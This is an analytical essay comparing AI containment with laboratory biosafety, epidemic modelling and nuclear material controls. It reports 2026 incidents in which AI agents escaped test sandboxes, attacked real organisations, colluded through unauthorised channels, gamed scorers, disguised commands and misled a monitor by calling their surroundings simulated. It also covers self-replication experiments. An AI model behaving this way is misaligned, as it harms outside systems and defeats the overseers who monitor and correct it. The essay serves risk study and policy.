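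Testing after training can also come too late. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised message between agents (models that use a computer to carry out tasks with many steps) to May 12, during a training run. The company did not yet have a finished model to assign to a level. A scheme like the biosafety levels would therefore have to set the barrier before training starts, based on a guess about what the model will become.

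Another weakness of testing AI models, Anthropic warns, is that they may recognise when they are being evaluated and behave better than usual. This problem doesn't arise with a laboratory culture of anthrax, because testing doesn't change how deadly it is.

### Escapes from laboratories and from test environments

In April 1979 anthrax spores drifted out of a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet weapons programme who later emigrated, wrote that one shift removed a clogged exhaust filter and the next started the machinery without it. The government blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted only in 1992 that the military was responsible, and scientists then showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

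The virus that causes SARS, a severe lung disease, escaped from laboratories at least three times after the World Health Organization declared the 2003 epidemic contained. In September 2003, a student in Singapore caught it from contaminated samples when he thought he was working only with West Nile virus. That December, a researcher at a biosafety level 4 laboratory in Taiwan caught it after cleaning up a spill. In Beijing in 2004, nine people fell ill after staff took virus they believed they had killed into an ordinary laboratory. The mother of one infected researcher died.

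People opened the way out in every one of these cases. The microbes then went wherever air or a human body carried them.

Several of the AI cases began the same way. Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents, all in cybersecurity exercises from the same outside partner. Claude was told to find a secret on a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. Claude entered real organisations' systems in seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours. In the worst run, Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

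Meta disclosed a similar case in August 2026. A person familiar with it told CNN (2026) that Meta allows limited internet access in some tests to imitate real threats, and that this test had a rare setup problem. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes a report that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular, the firm that ran that test, was also involved in similar incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. When several companies rely on the same supplier, one weakness can affect them all.

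The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, not through a setup error, as was then its normal practice. The model took actions outside the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted harmful code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge to accept it. The institute reported no real-world harm.

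These events appear to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found no further case as severe as its four incidents. But an earlier, narrower search had missed the fourth, which happened in January and was not discovered until August.

### A virus does not plan

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the setup errors at Meta and Anthropic with OpenAI's case, where nobody had left a route to the internet open. OpenAI had cut its test environment off from the internet, apart from one internal service that supplied software. In July 2026 its models found a flaw in that service unknown to the service's maker, used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

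METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, investigated independently. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, had used an unauthorised channel to exchange messages. Cotra (2026), another of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that 700 worked together against Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

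A laboratory's barriers face no opponent like this. If one agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way through, and 1,200 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a barrier that almost always holds against one agent can fail against many. An OpenAI agent that found a route could also tell the others. Microbes get many tries too, since a droplet may contain thousands of them, but they all make the same attempt, so a filter that stops one will stop nearly all the rest.

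The agents also adapted to repairs, whereas a virus does not look for another way out when a biologist seals a leaking cabinet. OpenAI's security staff closed a known route and rebuilt the affected service in early July, but by July 8 agents had found another way to reach the internet.

A more troubling difference is that an AI agent can mislead the safeguards meant to contain it. Anthropic tested whether its monitoring system, in which a second AI model reads an agent's reasoning and actions after the event, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this claim. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

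In a laboratory, a filter and a sealed suit usually fail for unrelated reasons, so using both greatly reduces the risk. But two AI safeguards can fail together if the same false story gets past both. A developer therefore needs some barriers that do not depend on interpreting what the AI agent writes, such as physically disconnecting it from all other systems.

Even a clever agent may not get past every barrier. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its four incidents. OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but it had not been running that monitoring on these tests. Both companies made these judgments in hindsight, when it is easier to identify a barrier that would have worked, and the next agent may look for a different weakness.

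### Misdirected effort or a wish to escape

The evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that models "escaped" while pursuing assigned tasks, rather than out of a desire to be free. In its first account of the break-in, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Anthropic likewise found that Claude had kept to the exercises it was given, with no sign that it had other goals or tried to evade oversight. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that the systems were real, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points.

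In its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had not deliberately tried to escape and had attacked largely because it believed the targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic thought it had given too much weight to what Claude said it believed. It had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 episode with stronger signs that the systems were real, and the model generally kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

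*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), by the UK institute's own researchers, also tested the defence that the model thought it was in a simulation. The researchers recreated the original exercise and found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They found similar but weaker results in models from other companies.

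The agents' goal was sometimes broader than solving the exercise. Greenblatt says OpenAI's agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent the following days trying to trick the automated scorer into accepting the cheated answers. Cotra reports that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. To fool the scorer, agents disguised which commands they were running in about 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues saw. The same trick could mislead a human reader.

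Cotra's impression is that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident was "more than 50% of the way" to AI seizing power outright. The route she has in mind starts with agents gaining lasting, hidden control inside an AI company, which she expects them to be capable of within six months. Nobody can check the 50% figure, since there is no scale for it, and she concedes that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid human notice. Her stronger point is that they could easily have avoided it if they had been trying to fool investigators instead of a scoring program.

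The motive matters after a breach, because an agent that is only trying to answer its exercise has less reason to hide or resist shutdown than one that is trying to stay free. It also matters for prevention, because developers can stop setting impossible tasks that reward searching for forbidden routes. In OpenAI's test, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board.

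The reply offers little reassurance to whoever designs the barrier, though. Simply pursuing a task was enough to get through OpenAI's isolation, so capable agents can look for ways around a barrier without any wish for freedom. The agents are also useful because they can plan, and a developer cannot remove that ability as a geneticist might remove a gene for a toxin.

Yet goal-directed behaviour allows a safeguard that is impossible with a pathogen such as Ebola. Some of OpenAI's agents saw what the others were doing and refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Developers can train a model to stop when it meets a boundary, as Anthropic has since tried to do with more of the exercises it left out of Mythos 5. In its tests, newer models misbehaved much less often, but still did so sometimes.

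### Useful AI needs contact with the outside world

A laboratory can study a virus for decades without letting it out, and still produce knowledge and medicines that others can use. But an AI model is useful when people give it work, and many jobs require access to email, websites or company records. A permanently sealed model would avoid most of the accidents that such access makes possible, but it would have little commercial value.

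That is true of a finished product but much less true of a test. The UK institute no longer enables internet access by default, and IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that Anthropic had restricted some kinds of access during testing. Isolation makes some tests less realistic and slows research. Laboratories accept comparable drawbacks at level 4, where putting on a suit and showering out can take a good part of the working day.

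The nearest biological equivalent to a released AI model may be a live vaccine, which is a weakened virus given to people. The oral polio vaccine has prevented millions of cases of paralysis, but in under-vaccinated communities the weakened virus occasionally spreads and regains its ability to cause paralysis. Companies similarly release AI models with safeguards, and test them without those safeguards to measure their full capabilities. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise computer infrastructure in one exercise could fall more than a hundredfold when it restored the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT.

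Safeguards on released models do not fully solve the containment problem, because some of the milder incidents happened during ordinary work. In October 2026 Anthropic described incidents from both tests and internal use in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies, or worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. Where Claude had permission to be on the internet, it had not breached containment. The company needed to limit what Claude could do with its access, and biosafety levels give little guidance on that.

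### Planning for barriers that fail

AI developers can learn most from biologists' experience of how barriers fail. The accident in Taiwan happened at a level 4 laboratory, and in Beijing the virus escaped through a step meant to make it harmless. Biologists responded by adding checks, without expecting any one to be perfect. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* grants that decades of such effort have greatly reduced laboratory accidents but not eliminated them.

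AI companies were slow to apply this lesson. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company relied on a single layer of defence where it needed several. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the institute's own case, arguing that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Biosafety follows the same rule, and laboratories add layers because people make mistakes. The rule is sound for AI too, and developers have the further reason that an agent may search for those mistakes.

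Incident reporting carries over more easily from laboratories to AI, since it depends on people noticing and passing on warnings. For more than a decade, the Soviet cover-up at Sverdlovsk kept doctors and foreign scientists from learning what had happened. Within OpenAI, one team had seen unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 security incident did not know about the message board or what it meant.

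The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. A letter to Meta from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) goes further, calling for federal containment requirements and disclosure duties. A California law that took effect in January 2026 already requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents. But it defines them largely by death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a break-in during a test that hurts nobody may not count. By contrast, American laboratories that hold the most dangerous microbes must report possible exposures even when nobody falls ill, and inspectors learn from these near-misses.

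A plan for containment failure also has to cover what happens outside the barrier. In Beijing, health officials traced and quarantined hundreds of contacts, and the outbreak stopped at nine cases. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It had no such rule in July. Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion first, stopped it on their own systems and disclosed it on July 16, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents.

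## Whether AI could spread like a virus

The Beijing outbreak stopped at nine cases because tracing and quarantine left the virus too few people to infect. Epidemiologists measure how close an outbreak is to stopping by its reproduction number, R, the average number of new infections one infection causes. In its simplest form, R is the number of people an infected person meets each day, multiplied by the chance of passing on the infection at each meeting and by the number of days the person stays infectious.

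Suppose each patient meets ten people a day, infects 2% of them and stays infectious for six days. R, the average number of people each patient infects, is then 10 × 0.02 × 6, or 1.2. One case leads to an average of 1.2 new cases in the first generation, 1.44 in the second and about 38 in the 20th. If doctors isolate every patient a day and a half sooner, R falls to 0.9. The expected number of new cases in the 20th generation is then about 0.12, so the outbreak has very probably ended by then. Health officials can therefore stop an outbreak without preventing every infection if they get R below 1, and lowering any of the three factors helps.

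### The same calculation for an AI model

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an AI agent as self-replicating when it sets up a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision, including the weights, the application code and the software needed to run them. For such an agent, the first term of R is the number of new machines a copy can reach each day. The second is the chance of taking over one of those machines and getting a working copy to run on it, and the third is how long a copy runs before somebody shuts it down.

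Harmful instructions spread more easily, passing from one AI agent to another while the agents stay where they are, and researchers have made a similar calculation for them. *AgentWorm* (2026) models 40,000 copies of OpenClaw, a program that lets people run an AI agent on their own computers, and assumes that each agent contacts five others per cycle of activity. In experiments, the instructions took hold in 84% of attempts on the most compliant AI model and 40% on the most cautious. At those rates, each infected agent would infect an average of 4.2 others per cycle (5 × 0.84) on the most compliant model and 2 on the most cautious.

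These figures cover a single cycle, so they leave out the third term, how long an infection lasts. If owners clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, an infection lasts 20 cycles on average, and R for the most cautious model is 40. Cleaning up half of them per cycle reduces R to 4, still far too high. In this model, quick repairs cannot stop the spread unless agents also become harder to infect or have fewer contacts.

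Models most often multiply because people choose to download them. An open-weight model can spread to a million users this way even if it cannot copy itself, so R, the reproduction number, does not apply. Shutting down a few machines would not reduce demand for the model. Download counts are therefore not evidence that AI spreads like a virus, although a self-copying agent might use the same download sites.

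### What tests of self-copying have found

METR described "rogue replication" in 2024 as a distinct threat, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Anthropic originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger its level 3 safeguards, but downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those triggers in 2026. OpenAI also moved it to a category that no longer delays releasing a model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes this history, and its results show that the ability was improving quickly over the same period.

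The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests divide self-replication into obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, setting up a copy and keeping it running. Tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing a financial service's identity checks. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models exceeded 60%. They were better at getting money and computing power than at setting up copies and keeping them running. The tasks were simplified, and a model that can do each part separately may still fail to do them all in sequence.

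Air and colleagues, from the nonprofit Palisade Research, tested the whole sequence by telling an agent to break into another machine and install a working AI model there. The target had a planted, easily exploited flaw and no defences. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 33% over a similar period. These agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model.

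The Qwen models did copy themselves. The most successful, which was small enough to run on a single data-centre chip, did so in 16 of 48 runs. These figures exclude refusals, which were common for some models. A larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs. In another test, the small Qwen model copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each new copy attacked the next machine without human help until the researchers stopped the experiment.

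A success rate of one in three would push R above 1 if each copy could make more than three attempts before shutdown. But that rate applies to machines that researchers had left open to attack. Nobody has measured the rate on ordinary machines, and nobody knows how many attempts a copy could make before its owner noticed.

In October 2026 Anthropic's researchers tested much cheaper hardware. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes three experiments. In the first, a small model with 9 billion weights got AI software running on eight of nine types of hardware. In the second, the researchers split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 Android TV boxes, where it ran very slowly. In the third, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, had to spread a smaller model through a closed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2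 spread it to all eight in four of five trials. Anthropic concluded that small models might be months away from copying themselves between household devices.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the software project Rocky Linux, replied that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. He had good grounds for the first two complaints. The imitation devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it ran on a separate server and spread a different model instead of copying itself. The devices also had an open connection that required no login, so it did not have to hack them. Anthropic acknowledged both limits and called the result an upper bound on success in the real world. Neither complaint affects the first experiment, which showed that even a small model can cope with unfamiliar hardware. Anthropic roughly estimated that a small model would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, assuming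 small models keep improving at their past rate.

Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes a university prototype of a computer virus that uses open-weight models to break into machines. It then runs the models on those machines' own chips, so it needs no separate server. Because people designed the software around the models for this purpose, the prototype is evidence about what an attacker could build but provides little evidence about what a model would do unprompted.

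A model that can copy itself will not necessarily try to. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no model attempt it spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which models did attempt it. In one, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when the task put them under strain and they had access to a cluster of computers. In the other, some models tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. Researchers had set up both situations to see whether models would try to copy themselves.

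An AI agent can also release a program that spreads, even if the agent does not copy itself. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that Anthropic gave three Claude agents conflicting instructions about the same software, and they deployed self-replicating malware against one another. The malware was an ordinary small program of a kind security staff have dealt with for decades, but they lack that experience with AI agents that write new malware during a dispute.

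### Why a large model spreads slowly

A virus copies itself using materials in the cell it infects, and a conventional computer worm likewise needs little beyond the machine it infects. Slammer, which infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes in January 2003, was 376 bytes long. By contrast, one AI model file in the Palisade experiments was about 119 gigabytes, some 300 million times as large. Sending it over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take about 13 hours.

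The copy then needs somewhere to run, and large models need specialised chips, most of which are in data centres where somebody pays for the electricity and expects to use the chips. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said that a model as powerful as Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself because it needs too many resources. He was more worried about criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks.

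Household devices are plentiful but have little computing power. Anthropic's 15 TV boxes together produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, or roughly a thousand words an hour. At that rate, an agent that needed 100,000 tokens to break into its next machine would take three days. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) ("The Claude team is at it again") reports the researchers' estimate that running AI on all of Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, would provide about as much computing power as a few dozen data-centre chips. Anthropic expects AI that copies itself between such devices to spread slowly, according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

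These limits matter less if an agent doesn't have to carry its weights with it. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent chose to download the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay, considers agents that copy only the small files holding their instructions and memories and find a model elsewhere to run them. File size would then be no obstacle, but each copy would still need a chip or a paid account that somebody could cut off.

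### What an agent can do that a virus cannot

A virus changes through random mutation, and most mutations do not help it, whereas an AI agent can read an error message and try something else. In Anthropic's experiments, passing notes about earlier failures to the next generation raised the success rate for setting up a model from 45% to as much as 84%, according to 华尔街见闻. A rate measured on the first few copies may therefore be too low for later ones.

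An agent might also pay for machines instead of breaking into them. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, which were also simplified, models did best at obtaining money and computing power. Live Science mentions an experimental agent, described by researchers linked to Alibaba, that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. It did not use the proceeds to copy itself, but it shows that an agent can start acquiring resources without being told to.

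An AI agent could also lie dormant. Some viruses do this in the body for years, but a flu outbreak ends when nobody is left to pass it on. A stored AI model needs no host, and if the last running copy stops, someone can start another from the file. So even if R is below 1 and the number of running copies is shrinking, the model may not disappear.

Cooperation between copies makes the calculation even less reliable. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, start with agents that work independently. In each period, each agent has a probability *q* of successfully adding new agents, each success adds κ agents on average, and a fraction μ of the existing agents disappears. On average, an agent therefore lasts 1/μ periods and adds κ*q* agents per period, so R = κ*q*/μ. A population of any size grows if *q* is greater than μ/κ.

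If the agents share what they find, a larger group has a better chance of success, so R rises with the size of the group. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's illustrations, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need 20% to maintain their numbers. Each doubling of the group reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4%, but a group of more than about 463 agents would still pass the threshold and grow. Ecologists see the same pattern in animals that need company to survive.

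This is the opposite of what usually happens in an epidemic, where R falls as the virus runs out of people to infect. A company might test a few agents, see their numbers shrink and wrongly conclude that thousands would be safe too. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for groups of up to 16. They recommend increasing the number of agents gradually in controlled conditions and measuring again with each new model.

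The threshold is a prediction, and nobody has observed it. The model assumes that spare computers never run short and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. Both assumptions favour growth. Ten thousand agents breaking into computers would probably attract more attention than ten, and Crawley and Tanaka suggest extending the model so that the rate of loss rises with the number of agents.

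### Manheim's comparison and what has changed

David Manheim's *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* compares biological risk and AI risk under three headings. The first is "attack surface", meaning the places where each can do harm. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little, have evolved defences and have been studied extensively. AI could harm people through computers, politics, courts, infrastructure and the economy, few of which were designed to withstand an attack.

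One reader objected that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems. Manheim answered that those hosts, like human ones, are stable and increasingly well understood. Another reader doubted that immunology is well understood, because if you asked an immunologist whether a new vaccine would cause an autoimmune reaction, they would tell you to run trials. Manheim replied that trials are at least a reliable way to find out, whereas nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it.

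His reply is persuasive about the harm AI might do, but the question of spread is narrower. Although a model could damage many other things, it can only copy itself onto computers. Engineers can test which machines it can take over, then repair them.

Manheim contrasted vast health budgets and a treaty against biological weapons with the few thousand people working to mitigate AI risk, on perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year. He described breaches of the treaty in recent decades as few, small and unsuccessful. This description is too generous, because the Soviet Union had joined the treaty before the Sverdlovsk leak and kept running a large secret weapons programme for years afterwards.

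The third heading is standards. Manheim's complaint that AI had no body to receive incident reports is now partly out of date. Under California's incident law, reports go to the state's emergency services office. European Union law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. By late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had also studied more than 30 advanced AI systems, giving governments better information than they had when Manheim wrote. There is still no international ban on dangerous AI comparable to the one on biological weapons.

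### Surveillance and notification

Health agencies find outbreaks because sick people visit doctors, laboratories identify the germ, and some cities test their sewage. To detect a spreading AI, data centre operators could watch for unexplained chip use, large data transfers and accounts that nobody recognises. Their job is easier in some ways, because computers can log every connection, while people cannot list everyone they stood near last week. Detection is harder outside data centres, where the owner of a hijacked TV box may notice only that films load slowly.

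Monitoring matters most inside AI companies, which already have both the weights and the chips. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, found that agents could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments there but could not make them highly robust against an active effort to shut them down. This is reassuring only if someone notices the deployment and tries to shut it down. For instructions that pass between agents, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) suggests checking the output of the most widely read agents first, as health officials might prioritise tracing a patient who has infected dozens of people.

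The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, give governments 48 hours to assess a worrying event. If it might become an international emergency, they must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of the assessment. A strange outbreak can qualify before anybody has died, because an event needs to meet only two of four criteria: serious health effects, unusual features, a risk of international spread, and a risk of restrictions on travel or trade.

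A rule for AI could similarly require a report whenever a model runs on machines without authorisation, even if it has done no harm. No worldwide agreement of this kind exists, and a channel for warnings between the United States and China would cover only two governments. Even a legal duty to report, like the one in the health regulations, may not be enough. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, other countries banned flights from the region within days. An AI company that reports an escape early may likewise end up worse off than a rival that hides one.

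### Quarantine and shutdown

Quarantine reduces the first term of R by keeping people who are or might be infected away from others. Disconnecting a computer does the same, and switching it off also ends the third term immediately. This is one of the few ways AI should be easier to handle than a disease. A government has no equivalent way to end a patient's infection, and quarantine can impose serious hardship on healthy people.

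Someone still has to find the machine and have the authority to act on it. In 2023 the FBI and its partners took over the servers that controlled Qakbot, a network of more than 700,000 infected computers, and used them to remove the malware. A model that copied itself from machine to machine would have no control servers to take over. Anthropic warned of this, and advised people to make their systems harder to infect and to prepare for a world where such replicators are "here to stay".

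### Vaccination and software patches

A software patch, which closes a flaw that attackers could use, is the nearest thing to a vaccine. If R is 3 in an unprotected population, fully protecting more than two thirds of its members brings R below 1, because each infection then reaches, on average, fewer than one person or machine it can infect. The general formula for this threshold is 1 − 1/R. Unlike a vaccine, a patch costs nothing to copy, and one engineer's repair can protect millions of machines the same day.

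People still have to install a patch for it to work. Microsoft released one for the flaw behind the WannaCry worm in March 2017, and two months later the worm hit more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed it. Many cheap TV boxes never receive updates. An AI agent can also look for another flaw, which a worm written for a single flaw cannot do. Patching lowers the agent's chance of success, but the two-thirds rule becomes unreliable if the agent can find a second way into machines that count as protected.

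Most people who recover from measles are immune for life, but a computer restored from a backup still has the flaw that let it be infected. *AgentWorm* therefore treats each cleaned-up agent as open to reinfection. Computers can become immune only if the first victims report what happened and the software's maker repairs the flaw for everyone. This makes incident reports more valuable for AI than for many diseases.

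### Whether anyone can recall released weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change the model or switch it off for all its customers at once. If it releases the weights, it can later delete the official download page, but not the copies other people have saved. The UK AI Security Institute notes that the developer cannot patch weaknesses in those copies. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it.

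Smallpox is the best example of recalling something that had spread everywhere. Vaccinators broke the last chain of transmission in 1977, and laboratories then destroyed their samples or sent them to one of two approved sites. This worked because the virus had no animal host and few laboratories held it. An AI model file, by contrast, can sit on any number of private disks for years and still work, so it is practically impossible to recall a model that has been widely downloaded.

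Defenders have only until such a model exists to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. In Palisade's tests the following spring, an open-weight Qwen model already matched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released in March.

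## Whether AI chips can be controlled like uranium

Someone who downloads a model's weights still needs chips to run it, and many more chips to train a better one. Few factories can make those chips, and a government can count the chips or block their sale, which it cannot do with a file. Several works that Hatz reviewed therefore treat advanced chips as the equivalent of fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction. Under one proposal, "Chips for Peace", member countries would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits broadly and withhold chips from countries that did not join.

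### Why fissile material is a good control point

Every known nuclear weapon needs fissile material. Even a hydrogen bomb needs a fission explosion to set it off.

Uranium ore is about as common as tin, but only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical and about 1% heavier. Enrichment plants separate the two by this difference in weight, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. A typical power reactor needs uranium enriched to 3.5–5%, while weapons makers usually want 90% or more. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes enrichment as the main barrier to making uranium for weapons. Plutonium forms inside reactors, but it has to be extracted from dangerously radioactive spent fuel.

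The International Atomic Energy Agency uses "significant quantities" to decide how much missing nuclear material its inspectors must be able to detect. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the agency's definition as roughly the amount for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. This is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or more) or 8 kg of plutonium. Both figures allow for material lost during manufacture.

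*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that these figures should be about eight times lower, or roughly 3 kg of uranium-235 and 1 kg of plutonium. A skilled designer can get an explosion from less material than a beginner can. But wherever the threshold is set, it stays useful for decades because the physics of the chain reaction doesn't change. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium in 1945, and the agency's figure is still 8 kg.

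This stability lets inspectors estimate a country's "breakout time", the shortest time in which it could enrich enough uranium for one weapon. They need to know how much uranium the country has, how enriched it is and how many centrifuges are running. Other governments then know roughly how long they would have to react.

Fissile material also gives off radiation, which lets inspectors identify it and measure its enrichment. But highly enriched uranium can be hard to detect, because it radiates weakly and a smuggler can shield it with lead. Even a large plant can stay hidden, as Iran's enrichment site at Natanz did until 2002.

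### The case for chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is easier to govern than AI's other ingredients, data, algorithms and skilled people. One reason is that large-scale training is hard to hide, because it takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in one large data centre. The kind of data centre that trained GPT-4 could probably draw more than 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 American homes, and only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023.

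Governments and owners can also deny people access to chips. Two people cannot use the same computing power at the same time, and whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else. An algorithm is much harder to withhold once somebody has published it. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

Chips are also easy to count, their speed is known, and a handful of companies control their supply. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It prints the circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands builds. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had designed more than 90% of the AI chips in data centres. By comparison, each dual-use good on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, so chips look easier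 to control than nuclear equipment in this respect.

In an appendix on uranium, Sastry and colleagues note that chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect at a border, and inspectors cannot use the methods that link radiation to a material's composition. They also warn against idealizing the system of nuclear controls, which governments built piecemeal over decades, usually after a crisis, and which did not stop North Korea from getting the bomb. Still, they think the system deserves some credit for the slow spread of nuclear weapons and the absence of nuclear terrorism.

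They also point out that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it is where processing happens. The counterpart of enriched uranium is the trained model, which people can copy. The same chips can train one model after another, so a government that counts chips and knows where they are still doesn't know what their owners have done with them. This is why proposals for AI treaties also include monitoring how chips are used.

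### A threshold that keeps falling

To apply the idea of a significant quantity to AI, a government would have to say how much computing makes a dangerous model. Lawmakers have so far picked round numbers, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes two of them. The European Union puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and an American export rule, which the government withdrew in May 2025, used 10^26.

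A training run of 10^26 operations would take roughly 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips working for 100 days. The H100, a common data-centre chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, the run takes 2.9 million chip-days.

The compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls as developers find better training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it falls about sixfold each year, based on 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Most tests become too easy within a year or two, so old and new models have rarely taken the same ones. To compare them, the researchers placed all the models and tests on one scale, using a formula in which a model's score depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty.

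If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a task that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years (10^26 ÷ 6²). Earlier research put the improvement closer to threefold a year, so the table gives both rates.

| Years from now | Operations needed (sixfold) | H100 chips for 100 days (sixfold) | Operations needed (threefold) | H100 chips for 100 days (threefold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
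| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 |

If bomb designers improved at the sixfold rate, the agency's 25 kg threshold for uranium-235 would have to fall to about 700 grams in two years, which would undermine the whole system of nuclear inspection. This difference in the rate of improvement is the biggest weakness in the comparison between chips and uranium. Chips would also become harder to detect, because 800 of them draw only about one megawatt, which would not stand out in an industrial district. Newer chips are faster than the H100, so the actual number needed would be smaller still.

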